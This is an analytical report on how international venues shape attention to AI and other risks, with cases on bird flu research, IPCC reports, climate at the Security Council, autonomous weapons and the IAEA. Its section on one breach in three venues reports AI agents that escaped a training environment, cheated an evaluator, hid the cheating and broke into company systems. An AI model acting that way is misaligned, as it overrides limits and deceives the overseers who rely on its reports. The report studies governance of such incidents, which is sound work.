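The Dialogue's first session received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to make capacity-building their top priority, according to IT-Online. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

Two participants, for example, had very different priorities. The Global South Alliance's civil society submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), asked for agreed "red lines" around uses of AI that threaten human rights, democracy and social well-being. CCIA (2026), an American technology trade association, wanted companies to take part on an equal footing with governments.

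The meeting's published themes look more like the governments' ranking than everyone else's. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes as closing AI divides, strengthening capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperation. The summary also records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills.

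Three features of the Dialogue could explain this. Its founding resolution directs it towards the Sustainable Development Goals and digital divides, although the first of the resolution's seven listed themes is safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The two co-chairs, both ambassadors, choose the main topics and write the summary. The first session also had no procedure for negotiating a text, so the co-chairs could report a request for red lines, but governments had no way to agree on any.

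The consultation is weaker evidence than the number of submissions suggests. People chose whether to respond, and the published result gives each group's first choice but not its margin. A government that puts capacity-building first may also be thinking of safety, since a country without trained staff can't test a model. Even so, the ranking shows that an AI venue where only governments speak is likely to start with different priorities than one open to everybody.

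### Two meetings on consecutive days

In September 2025 the Council and the Assembly discussed AI one day apart, at the same headquarters and with many of the same governments. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes both meetings.

At the Council on 24 September, many speakers wanted formal controls on military AI. Pakistan's defence minister said the fighting with India that May was the first time one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another. The Assembly left military AI out at the launch of the Global Dialogue on 25 September, where delegates discussed economic growth, medicines and energy, as well as misinformation and threats to human rights.

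Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at both. He told the Council that humans must keep authority over life-and-death decisions and that military uses needed legal reviews and safeguards. The next day he promised that the Dialogue would consider AI's social, economic, ethical, technical, cultural and linguistic implications. Since his opinions presumably hadn't changed overnight, this is about the closest the AI record comes to isolating the effect of the venue.

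The Council restricted discussion less than the Dialogue did. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that Council members also raised digital inequality. The announced aims included getting the most benefit from AI as well as reducing its risks. At an earlier Council meeting, in December 2024, Guterres had warned that "AI" must never stand for "advancing inequality". The Council's mandate states a broad purpose, and a determined speaker can connect almost any topic to peace. Resolution 79/325 explicitly excludes one subject, which leaves speakers at the Dialogue much less room to raise it.

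### What the Council left out in 2026

The Council's September 2026 meeting focused more on safety. Ramos complained the following month that the briefing had ignored AI's effects on jobs, inequality and society. Ramos argued that these effects were already harming people and could be as serious as losing control of AI agents, and also mentioned discrimination by algorithms, young people's mental health and online violence against women. Ramos partly blamed the Council's mandate, and added that many members had said they did not want to intrude on other UN bodies' work.

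Ramos thought the guest list made things worse. The non-government speakers were three company chiefs and Yoshua Bengio, with no women and nobody from civil society or the global South. France could have invited the Panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, who would have represented all three groups.

The criticism is fair about jobs and mental health but less so about power. Bengio named concentration of power as one of three major threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Clément Delangue's complaint about unequal access, reported in dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), was also partly about power, since it covered the gap between a few companies and countries and everyone else. A peace and security mandate can apparently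 accommodate concerns about who holds power more easily than concerns about job losses.

The British speech suggests how social risks drop out of Security Council discussions. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband briefly acknowledged that people would need help to adjust to changes at work. He then listed jobs, child protection and financial stability among the subjects for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Britain expected another venue to deal with these risks, which is sensible if the G20 does so. Ramos fears that nobody will take responsibility when everyone shares it.

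### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits have no charter, so their agendas are good evidence of how much a host can influence which risks get attention. Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 began with discussions of misuse, unpredictable advances in capability, loss of control and the effects of advanced AI on society. Its declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Six months later, a smaller summit in Seoul covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety.

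France's summit in February 2025 had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust (which included safety), and global governance. The final statement covered access, labour markets and the environment, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it. The British government complained that the statement didn't address national security enough. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said at the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

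India organised its February 2026 summit in New Delhi around people, planet and progress. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of seven working themes, which also included skills, inclusion, science and access to AI resources. Guterres again adapted his message to the setting. According to UNRIC's list, he warned the Paris summit about a world of "haves and have-nots" and called for a $3 billion fund to spread AI's benefits during his visit to India.

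The host is the obvious but not the only possible explanation for the change in agenda between 2023 and 2026. Britain, France and India each had reasons to choose the agenda they did. But over the same period, the United States gained a new government that disliked talk of AI safety, and far more people began using AI at work. Even if Britain had hosted the 2025 summit, the agenda might still have shifted towards opportunity.

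Safety work also continued after the summits dropped "safety" from their title. The International AI Safety Report, commissioned at Britain's summit, appeared shortly before both the Paris and New Delhi summits, and the national AI institutes kept testing models. The agenda determined what presidents and prime ministers discussed in public, but specialists by then had other places to meet.

### One breach in three venues

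The Panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to the brief, the agents were taking part in cybersecurity training and tests between May and July 2026. It reports that they escaped, exchanged messages, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems, and that no person directed the individual steps.

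The agents' motive puzzled investigators. According to Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?*, investigators first thought the agents were looking for the answers to a hard test. They later found that the agents had obtained the answers within hours and then worked hard to hide how they had done it.

Within six days in September, the Panel, the Council and the leaders of the United States and China all dealt with this incident or the danger it had revealed.

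The Panel's brief, published on the 21st, drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the evaluation group METR and other research. The immediate lesson, according to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), was that basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected. The Panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Greater skill would make the problem worse, because an agent with the wrong goal would be better at pursuing it. The Panel did not estimate the likelihood of a severe loss of control or make recommendations, but it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt.

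Some experts thought the Panel should have focused on OpenAI's conduct rather than the model's. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving the agents a fixed goal, taking away the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing few rules. They accuse the Panel of moving the blame from the company to the model, and of reading human motives into text that a language model produces from its training data and context. They would start with the company's legal liability, which wouldn't require settling the scientific dispute about catastrophic risk.

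The objection illustrates the expertise filter well, though it is somewhat unfair to the brief. The Panel acknowledged that goal-directed behaviour follows from companies' choices about training and deployment. It also discussed liability, and raised difficulties about proving causation, defining reasonable care and paying for losses too large for one firm. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be negligent and also have a training method that it doesn't understand, but they lead to different remedies. Better security and the threat of a lawsuit might be enough if bad security were the whole problem, but probably not if training produces agents that look for ways around security measures.

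Two days after the brief appeared, Bengio raised the subject at the Council and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that France's foreign minister compared the state of AI to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and to the start of the atomic age. At the same meeting, Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, objected to "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery". He drew lessons about transparency and defenders' access to AI.

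The American and Chinese governments were more worried about misreading each other. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, citing Reuters, reports that they proposed a channel before their leaders met in Washington, partly to stop one side from mistaking an autonomous system's action for an attack. They announced it on the 26th, along with plans to improve crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche raises the problem of how Washington would convince Beijing that nobody had sent a similar swarm if one entered Chinese infrastructure.

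Even this channel will have something like a mandate, because someone has to decide what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in the same article asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

In Geneva on 7 September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke about the dangers of autonomous agents. He called advanced AI a possible existential risk, according to the OECD's *UN Human Rights Chief Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). That concern is very different from the privacy and discrimination cases that human rights bodies usually handle.

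| Venue or speaker | Danger emphasised | Response discussed |
|---|---|---|
| The Panel | Training that gives agents goals of their own, and weak containment | Options from other industries, without recommendations |
| Briefers at the Council | Threats that no country can contain alone; unequal access to AI | Incident reporting, common testing standards, narrow agreements |
| The United States and China | One side mistaking an AI accident for an attack | A channel for incidents and a regular dialogue |
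| The UN human rights chief | Autonomous agents and weapons as a threat to humanity | Regulation, accountability for companies, independent verification |

Everyone in the table was worried about loss of control, whatever the venue. The venue had more to do with which consequence they feared and what they proposed to do about it. That difference will matter in the next accident, because an incident channel between two capitals won't compensate a company whose servers an agent has broken into, and a liability rule won't calm a general who thinks an attack has begun.

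### Has anyone counted?

To test carefully whether the venue matters, researchers could record which risks each speech and document mentions at each AI venue over several years, then compare each risk's share of the mentions across venues. Nobody appears to have published such a count for the bodies that now deal with advanced AI.

The closest study compares types of author instead of venues. In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021), Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues examined 112 documents on AI ethics from 25 countries, written between 2016 and mid-2019, to see how many of 25 ethical topics each covered and in what depth. Documents from governments and non-governmental organisations covered more topics than those from companies, paid more attention to law and regulation, and drew on wider consultation. This supports the idea that it matters who takes part, but the result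 may not apply to a UN debate, which is very different from a company's guidelines.

Counting mentions gives a measure of attention to AI in general. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's General Debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. The venue was the same both times, so it can't account for the increase.

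### Cause and selection

The main problem with all this evidence is that governments choose venues partly according to which risks they already care about. Suppose half of governments worry only about AI weapons and the other half only about access to AI. If the first group meets at the Council and the second at the Global Dialogue, the two agendas will not overlap, even though neither venue has changed any government's priorities.

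There are signs throughout the AI record that governments' existing priorities shape what a venue covers. France wanted the Council to discuss frontier AI, so it called a meeting on the subject and invited people who build the technology. Governments wanted the Panel kept away from military matters and wrote the exclusion themselves. The Dialogue's capacity-building theme may also only reflect what most governments wanted from the UN before the Dialogue existed.

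Events can also draw attention to the same risks in every venue at once. The Council met after the Hugging Face breach, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of catastrophe, and calls from AI companies for a slowdown. The Secretary-General had called runaway AI an existential threat days before the Assembly's session opened. Diplomats in New York would probably have focused on these risks whatever their mandates.

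The breach is also a biased example because it was famous, and a famous event can get attention in almost any venue. The mistranslation into Tigrinya that turned antibiotics into insecticides could kill a patient, but it appeared in the Panel's report and no government called a Council meeting about it. Venues probably matter most for harms like this, which accumulate slowly without a single alarming event. Researchers also have the least evidence for comparing how venues treat these harms, because most venues keep no record of what they failed to discuss.

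Comparisons that hold something constant are more convincing. Guterres changed his emphasis when he moved from the Council to the Assembly, which is hard to explain by a change in his beliefs. But this shows only that a venue affects what people say, and he may have had the same priorities all along. Another partial test is the Council's presidency, which passes each month to the next member in English alphabetical order. South Korea and France therefore did not choose to preside in September, when heads of government come to New York. Their meetings on AI had an unusually senior audience because of the calendar, though both countries chose the subject.

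Selection and influence can also both be real, at different times. Governments wrote the non-military clause to suit their aims in the summer of 2025, before any swarm of agents had escaped. By September 2026, the Panel was suggesting that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, but the clause still applied. The Assembly can reconsider it at the session that opens in September 2027. If an army loses control of an AI agent before then, the Panel will have no mandate to investigate, even if most of the governments that wrote the clause want it to.

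## What do earlier cases show about venue and attention to risk?

Older disputes make it easier to separate a venue's influence from the priorities governments bring to it. In some, two groups considered nearly the same question, while in others one subject moved through several bodies over many years. The four cases here concern bird flu research, climate science, climate change at the Security Council, and autonomous weapons. Something besides the venue also changed in each case, so they provide much weaker evidence than experiments would.

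### Two unpublished papers on bird flu

In 2011 two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one led from the University of Wisconsin, finished studying how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. The virus rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. The findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains or help someone make one. The journals *Science* and *Nature* were considering the papers when the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them.

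The board has 25 voting seats, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. Its members' fields include microbiology, public health, plant health, national security, law enforcement and scientific publishing, and 15 federal agencies take part without a vote. On 20 December 2011 the government announced the board's advice to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The advice did not bind the authors or the journals. Board members explained it in a paper of 31 January 2012, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had agreed unanimously that full publication would do more harm than good.

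The World Health Organization (WHO) then invited 22 people to a closed meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. KCUR's *Questions About Bird Flu Research Swirl Around Private WHO Meeting* (2012) describes the group as scientists whose laboratories had done the work, other flu virologists, government officials, journal editors and one expert on research ethics. They read both the full papers and the shortened versions, and recommended full publication after a delay, during which officials would explain the research to the public and review laboratory safety. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that only Paul Keim, who chaired the US board, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the studies, opposed full publication.

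The US government reconvened its board on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. This time all 18 voting members supported publishing the Wisconsin paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of the Dutch paper after further changes, according to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). *Nature* published the Wisconsin paper on 2 May, and *Science* published the Dutch paper in June.

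The board and the WHO group differed mainly in how many of their members had a stake in flu research. The split was not between security experts and scientists, since most of the board members who signed the January paper worked at universities and medical schools. CIDRAP News (2012) reports that WHO chose its participants largely because they had played some part in the research or in supplying the original viruses, or might help carry out a solution. Keim called them an important group of flu scientists, but only part of the global community that needed to be consulted.

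WHO also asked a narrower question. Keiji Fukuda, who led the meeting, said that it was not a broad debate about research versus security and started from the premise that research and access to information were essential. WHO had its own interest in protecting a framework for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of studying them, which its member states had adopted in May 2011 after years of difficult negotiation. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that this interest and the heavy involvement of scientists would both tilt the group against restrictions.

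Keim and Fauci kept to the earlier American position in Geneva even though nearly everyone around them disagreed. This suggests that who was invited affected the result more than anything about the discussion did.

The board's reversal in March is much weaker evidence of a venue effect, because the same body made both decisions. The authors had clarified their findings and added data, and the majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, though the six dissenters thought the Dutch paper would. Members had also discovered that their original plan was impractical, because it depended on sending the missing details to scientists who needed them. Board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency was willing to do this.

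Geneva may still have influenced the vote indirectly. The majority worried that other countries would think the United States was holding back useful health information, and Fukuda attended the March meeting. In a letter reported in CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, accused the National Institutes of Health, which organised the meeting, of choosing an agenda and speakers that would produce the outcome it got. He complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research themselves. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), Amy Patterson, the agency's associate director for science policy, rejected the charge, saying that Osterholm had received the draft agenda and sent no comments, and that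 the board's own members were there to give impartial expert advice.

Both groups concentrated on whether to publish. Sandman thought the argument had distracted people from what the papers implied about the risk of a natural pandemic, which was probably the more useful lesson for most governments. Whether laboratories should do such experiments at all was left mostly to the researchers. In January 2012 they announced a voluntary 60-day pause, and they ended it a year later, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

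### How often climate reports mention extreme warming

A scientific panel can study a subject for decades and still give little space to its worst outcomes. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) examined whether the IPCC had done this. They counted every temperature written in the form "3°C" in the full text of six reports published between 2013 and 2019, then compared the counts with a published estimate of how likely each level of warming would be at a given concentration of carbon dioxide.

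At 700 parts per million, which many scenarios exceed by 2100, warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two thirds but made up just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a probability of 10% but made up less than 1% of the mentions. Over half of all mentions were of 1.5°C.

These figures depend a good deal on the assumptions. One of the six reports was a special report on 1.5°C, which governments requested in 2015. Without it, mentions and probabilities roughly match at 550 parts per million, the level that Jehn and colleagues expected if governments carried out their stated policies. The counts are also crude. The 2014 volume on impacts mentions 8°C only three times, and one of those mentions is about the temperature that suits salmon, not global warming.

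The follow-up study, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, covers a longer period and is more informative about causes. Jehn, Kemp and colleagues searched the IPCC's reports up to April 2022 and found about 11,000 mentions of temperatures. In the first four assessments, the mentions were split about equally between temperatures above and below 2°C. In the sixth, only 14% were above 2°C. The researchers also checked a sample of 60 mentions for each temperature to see how many referred to global warming. About 70–90% did for temperatures up to 4°C, but only 10–40% did for higher ones, so the reports contained even less about extreme warming than the raw counts suggested.

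When Jehn posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that counting mentions of temperatures could miss research on extreme warming. Most studies of climate impacts use a very high emissions scenario, which implies about 4.3°C of warming, and they may name the scenario without giving a temperature. Jehn replied that mentions of this scenario had risen by only about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, while the shift in the temperatures mentioned was much larger. But if the reports discuss that scenario about as often as before, they are hardly ignoring extreme warming. Another commenter suspected that many mentions of 1.5°C and 2°C merely restated governments' targets. Both objections are strong and cast doubt on the claim of a large research gap.

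The IPCC's focus changed even though the body stayed the same. Governments formally adopted a 2°C goal in 2010 and added 1.5°C in 2015, and IPCC authors wrote more about the temperatures that governments were discussing. The panel's own procedure may have had little to do with the change. When Jehn and colleagues searched two academic databases for their first study, they found a very similar distribution, so the IPCC may only have reflected a pattern that already existed in the research.

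### Do scientists prefer less dramatic findings?

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues proposed a different explanation for missing extremes. They argued that scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for mild ones because their profession values restraint, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with actual outcomes, and interviewed scientists who worked on ozone and on the West Antarctic ice sheet.

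Sea level was their clearest example. The IPCC's 2001 report projected a rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. For its 2007 report, the IPCC could not model how quickly polar ice might start to flow into the ocean, so it left any acceleration out of its projected range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100 and stated this omission. Some individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres.

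Brysse and colleagues suggested that the tendency may be stronger in groups writing an assessment than in scientists working alone, because the group has to reach consensus. This part of their argument concerns venues, but it rests mainly on the ice sheet case. They also acknowledged that they had few cases and that the IPCC's first report had predicted more warming than occurred.

Public criticism can have the same effect without any consensus rule. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of raising a false alarm. A spokesman said NASA would put out no more press releases until it had a complete story.

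Newer evidence suggests the opposite. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six IPCC assessments and ten American and British news outlets. The summaries that governments approve tended towards the more severe end of the technical summaries, and newspapers went further. Both stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepts.

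Roger Pielke Jr., a longstanding critic of the IPCC whose earlier work Brysse and colleagues had used, considers this the first evidence that the IPCC's process amplifies the science. His *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* extends the conclusion to the peer-reviewed literature, which Galiani and colleagues did not include in their comparison. The two findings are compatible, because a summary can be more severe than the technical text beneath it even when that text is too cautious. Together, however, they make it hard to maintain that consensus always pushes a report towards milder conclusions. Delegates weaken passages about who is responsible for emissions but apparently let the larger estimates of damage stand.

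### Climate change at the Security Council

Governments have also taken climate change to the UN Security Council, a body that deals with war. Britain held the Council's first debate on the subject on 17 April 2007, and 55 delegations spoke. Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, argued that an unstable climate would worsen familiar causes of conflict, such as competition for water and mass migration. Papua New Guinea, speaking for Pacific island states, said their populations faced dangers as serious as those of nations threatened by guns and bombs. China replied that the Council lacked the professional competence to handle the subject, and Pakistan objected on behalf of developing countries that the Council was encroaching on other UN bodies.

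The security framing did give officials who planned peace operations a reason to study rainfall and grazing land, which nobody in the UN climate talks had ever asked them to do. In 2011 the Council agreed on a statement that climate change might in the long run aggravate existing threats to peace. In a 2017 resolution on the Lake Chad region, it named drought, water scarcity and land degradation among the causes of instability there, and asked for better risk assessments. The UN set up a small team on climate and security in 2018, and its mission in Somalia later gained an adviser on the subject.

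The Council did not discuss binding limits on the emissions that cause climate change or decide who should pay for sea walls, and it rarely discussed slow harm in peaceful countries. Research on climate and conflict has a similar bias. *Sampling Bias in Climate–Conflict Research* (Adams et al., 2018) found that studies concentrate on places that already have violence rather than those most exposed to climate change. The link between climate and war is also modest. *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict* (Mach et al., 2019) reports eleven experts' judgements. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of conflict risk over the previous century. The experts considered poverty and weak government much more important.

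Ireland and Niger tried to get the Security Council to consider climate risks more regularly. Their draft resolution would have had the Secretary-General take these risks into account in conflict prevention and report on them within two years. More than 110 countries co-sponsored it, but Russia vetoed it on 13 December 2021. Twelve members voted for it, India voted against and China abstained.

India and Russia did not dispute that the climate was changing. India argued that the resolution would move decisions from the UN climate talks, where every country takes part, to a body that includes few developing countries and several of the largest historical emitters. Russia said the resolution would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one. Their objections show that governments expect a venue to affect outcomes, although they could be wrong.

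National politics explains much of the rest. Germany had shelved a similar draft in 2020 because the Trump administration opposed it. The United States voted for the 2021 text under President Biden, even though the Council's mandate had not changed.

### Autonomous weapons in three venues

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that once someone activates the weapon, it attacks when its sensors detect a match for a stored description of the target, so the operator may not know exactly what it will hit or when. Not all of these weapons use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous.

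The debate over autonomous weapons reached the UN's Human Rights Council in May 2013, in a report by Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings. Heyns asked whether a machine should ever have the power of life and death over people, and who would be responsible if it killed the wrong person. His report covered policing as well as war, and he called on governments to stop developing and using these weapons until they had agreed on rules. The United States wanted the discussion to continue in a forum that specialised in the laws of war.

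That November, governments took the question to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The change of venue narrowed the subject. The Convention applies to armed conflict, so the talks left out police use of autonomous weapons. Members discussed whether such a weapon could tell a soldier from a civilian or avoid excessive civilian harm. Delegates still raised moral objections to letting a machine kill, but they now had to connect them to the laws of war.

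The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in December 2023. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns, which brought back much of what talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had pushed aside. Moving to the Assembly also let the more than 60 UN members that had never joined the Convention take part.

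| Venue | Main question | Decision rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council, 2013 | Should a machine have the power to kill people, in war or policing? | Majority of 47 members | A report and a debate |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, since 2013 | Can these weapons comply with the laws of war, and what limits do they need? | Consensus of 128 parties | Two more years to develop an instrument |
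| General Assembly, since 2023 | What are the wider dangers, and should governments negotiate a treaty? | One vote per state | Large majorities, but no binding rules |

The Convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed the negotiations on a binding instrument that about 100 governments wanted. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Their opposition was enough to block it under the consensus rule.

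Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal status it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. Some formal sessions had already been cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων* (2026), and some observers and former officers now want states to prepare for talks outside this framework.

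In 1996, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which operates by consensus, agreed only on partial limits on landmines. A group of states then negotiated a complete ban outside the Convention and signed it in 1997. Leaving the consensus body made a stronger treaty possible, but the United States, Russia and China, which had some of the largest stocks, never joined.

The venue clearly changed which aspects of autonomous weapons governments discussed, but it explains less about their positions. Russia resisted binding rules in both Geneva and New York. The United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution in 2023 but against the one in October 2026. By then its government had changed, and the new text went further by calling for negotiations. Wars in Ukraine and elsewhere had also made these weapons far more familiar than they were in 2013.

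### Which filters do the cases support?

Attendance has the best support of the five filters, because the two groups that reviewed the bird flu papers considered nearly the same question. Expertise probably mattered too, but we can't separate its effect from that of attendance in this case. The flu specialists in Geneva understood the benefits of the research better than most people, and many also depended on it for their careers.

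A body's mandate seems to determine which parts of a risk it discusses more than whether it discusses the risk at all. The Security Council took up climate change by connecting it to conflict, and states meeting under the weapons convention discussed autonomous weapons by connecting them to the laws of war. Both gave much less attention to the parts that didn't fit their mandates, such as emissions in the first case and policing in the second.

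The weapons convention's consensus rule allowed delegates to discuss autonomous weapons for more than ten years, but it kept a large majority from turning their concern into a treaty. There is weaker evidence that consensus also makes scientists understate a danger, and the study by Galiani and colleagues counts against that claim.

Hosting alone brought little lasting influence. As president in 2007, Britain could put climate change before the Council, but neither it nor any later president could make the Council adopt a regular process. An organiser who also chooses the participants has more power, so Osterholm's complaint about the speakers mattered whether or not it was fair.

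Nobody has yet run the comparison that would settle most of this question for AI. Governments could give the same confidential file on an AI incident to two groups, one of AI developers and the other of people from public health, aviation safety and law, and ask both the same questions. Since both groups would have the same file, it could not explain any difference in the dangers they listed.

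## What happens when a technical agency reports to the Security Council?

Inspectors can show that a government broke the rules, but they usually can't punish it. The UN Security Council can, but it relies on others for technical facts. Governments have tried to combine the two since 1946, first for atomic energy and later for chemical weapons. An AI agency that refers violations to the Council would be another version of this arrangement, which has disappointed its designers more often than not.

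### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution created the UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons and keep atomic energy peaceful. Its members were the states on the Security Council plus Canada, which had taken part in the wartime bomb project. On security matters, the Commission took directions from the Council and answered to it. The Soviet Union had insisted on this in talks the month before, because it had a veto in the Council and few allies in the Assembly.

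Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as the American delegate, presented the plan on 14 June. Its international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and would license and inspect the rest. Much of this came from an earlier report by a group of advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The advisers had relied on early warning. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, everyone would know long before that government had a bomb. Baruch also wanted punishment, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

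Dean Acheson, the State Department official who had overseen the earlier report, thought the clause was a mistake. He believed that punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rule, so the clause added little except a reason for the Soviet Union to reject the plan.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months. Only the United States had any to destroy. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. That December the Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the report still needed the Council's support. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's reports, including the proposed limit on the veto, and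 in 1952 the Assembly dissolved the Commission.

The dispute over the veto was only one cause of the failure. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who also blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. In another study Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues compare the plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By then the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers see a similar benefit in restraint.

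### Finding facts without a veto

The governments that founded the IAEA in 1957 did not change the Security Council veto. They gave the agency the job of establishing the facts and left the Council to decide how to respond.

Under the IAEA's Statute, each government on the Board of Governors has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13 of the Board's 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. Those states nearly always have a seat, but none of them can block a finding alone. The Statute also bars the director general and staff from taking instructions from any government.

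Referral follows Article XII.C. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, by Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, lists the steps. Inspectors report a violation to the director general, who sends the report to the Board. The Board makes a formal finding, calls on the state to correct the violation, and reports the case to the agency's members, the Council and the UN General Assembly. It can do these three things together or one at a time. If the state still doesn't comply, the Board can cut off the agency's technical help.

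The Board can also notify the Council under Article III.B.4 when a question falls within the Council's competence. This doesn't require a finding that anyone broke the rules.

New Paradigms Forum, a website on security policy, points out that the Board "shall", not "may", report non-compliance under Article XII.C. In practice the Board has treated reporting as a choice. The Statute doesn't define non-compliance precisely or set a deadline, so a majority that prefers to wait can avoid calling a case non-compliance or postpone the report. Goldschmidt criticised the Board for treating Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt inconsistently. South Korean scientists, for example, had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. In 2004 the Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance, although it had reported Libya earlier that year.

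Findlay (2015) explains in *Proliferation Alert!* that since 2003 the agency's staff have not considered themselves bound to use the term "non-compliance" in every case. They describe what inspectors found, and the Board decides what to call it. Findlay supports this because it protects the staff's reputation for neutrality and makes governments take responsibility for a political judgement.

### Eight referrals

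The Board has referred six states to the Security Council, two of them twice.

| Referral | What the agency reported | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | A secret enrichment programme | Condemned Iraq, already under sanctions, and demanded full disclosure |
| Romania, 1992 | A small plutonium experiment under the former dictatorship, disclosed by its successors | Nothing; the Board had reported it for information |
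| North Korea, 1993 | Refusal to admit inspectors to two suspected waste sites | Urged it to comply, without sanctions |
| North Korea, 2003 | Expulsion of inspectors | Nothing until North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Libya, 2004 | A secret weapons programme that Libya had agreed to give up | Welcomed Libya's decision |
| Iran, 2006 | Years of undeclared nuclear work | Ordered it to stop enrichment, then imposed sanctions |
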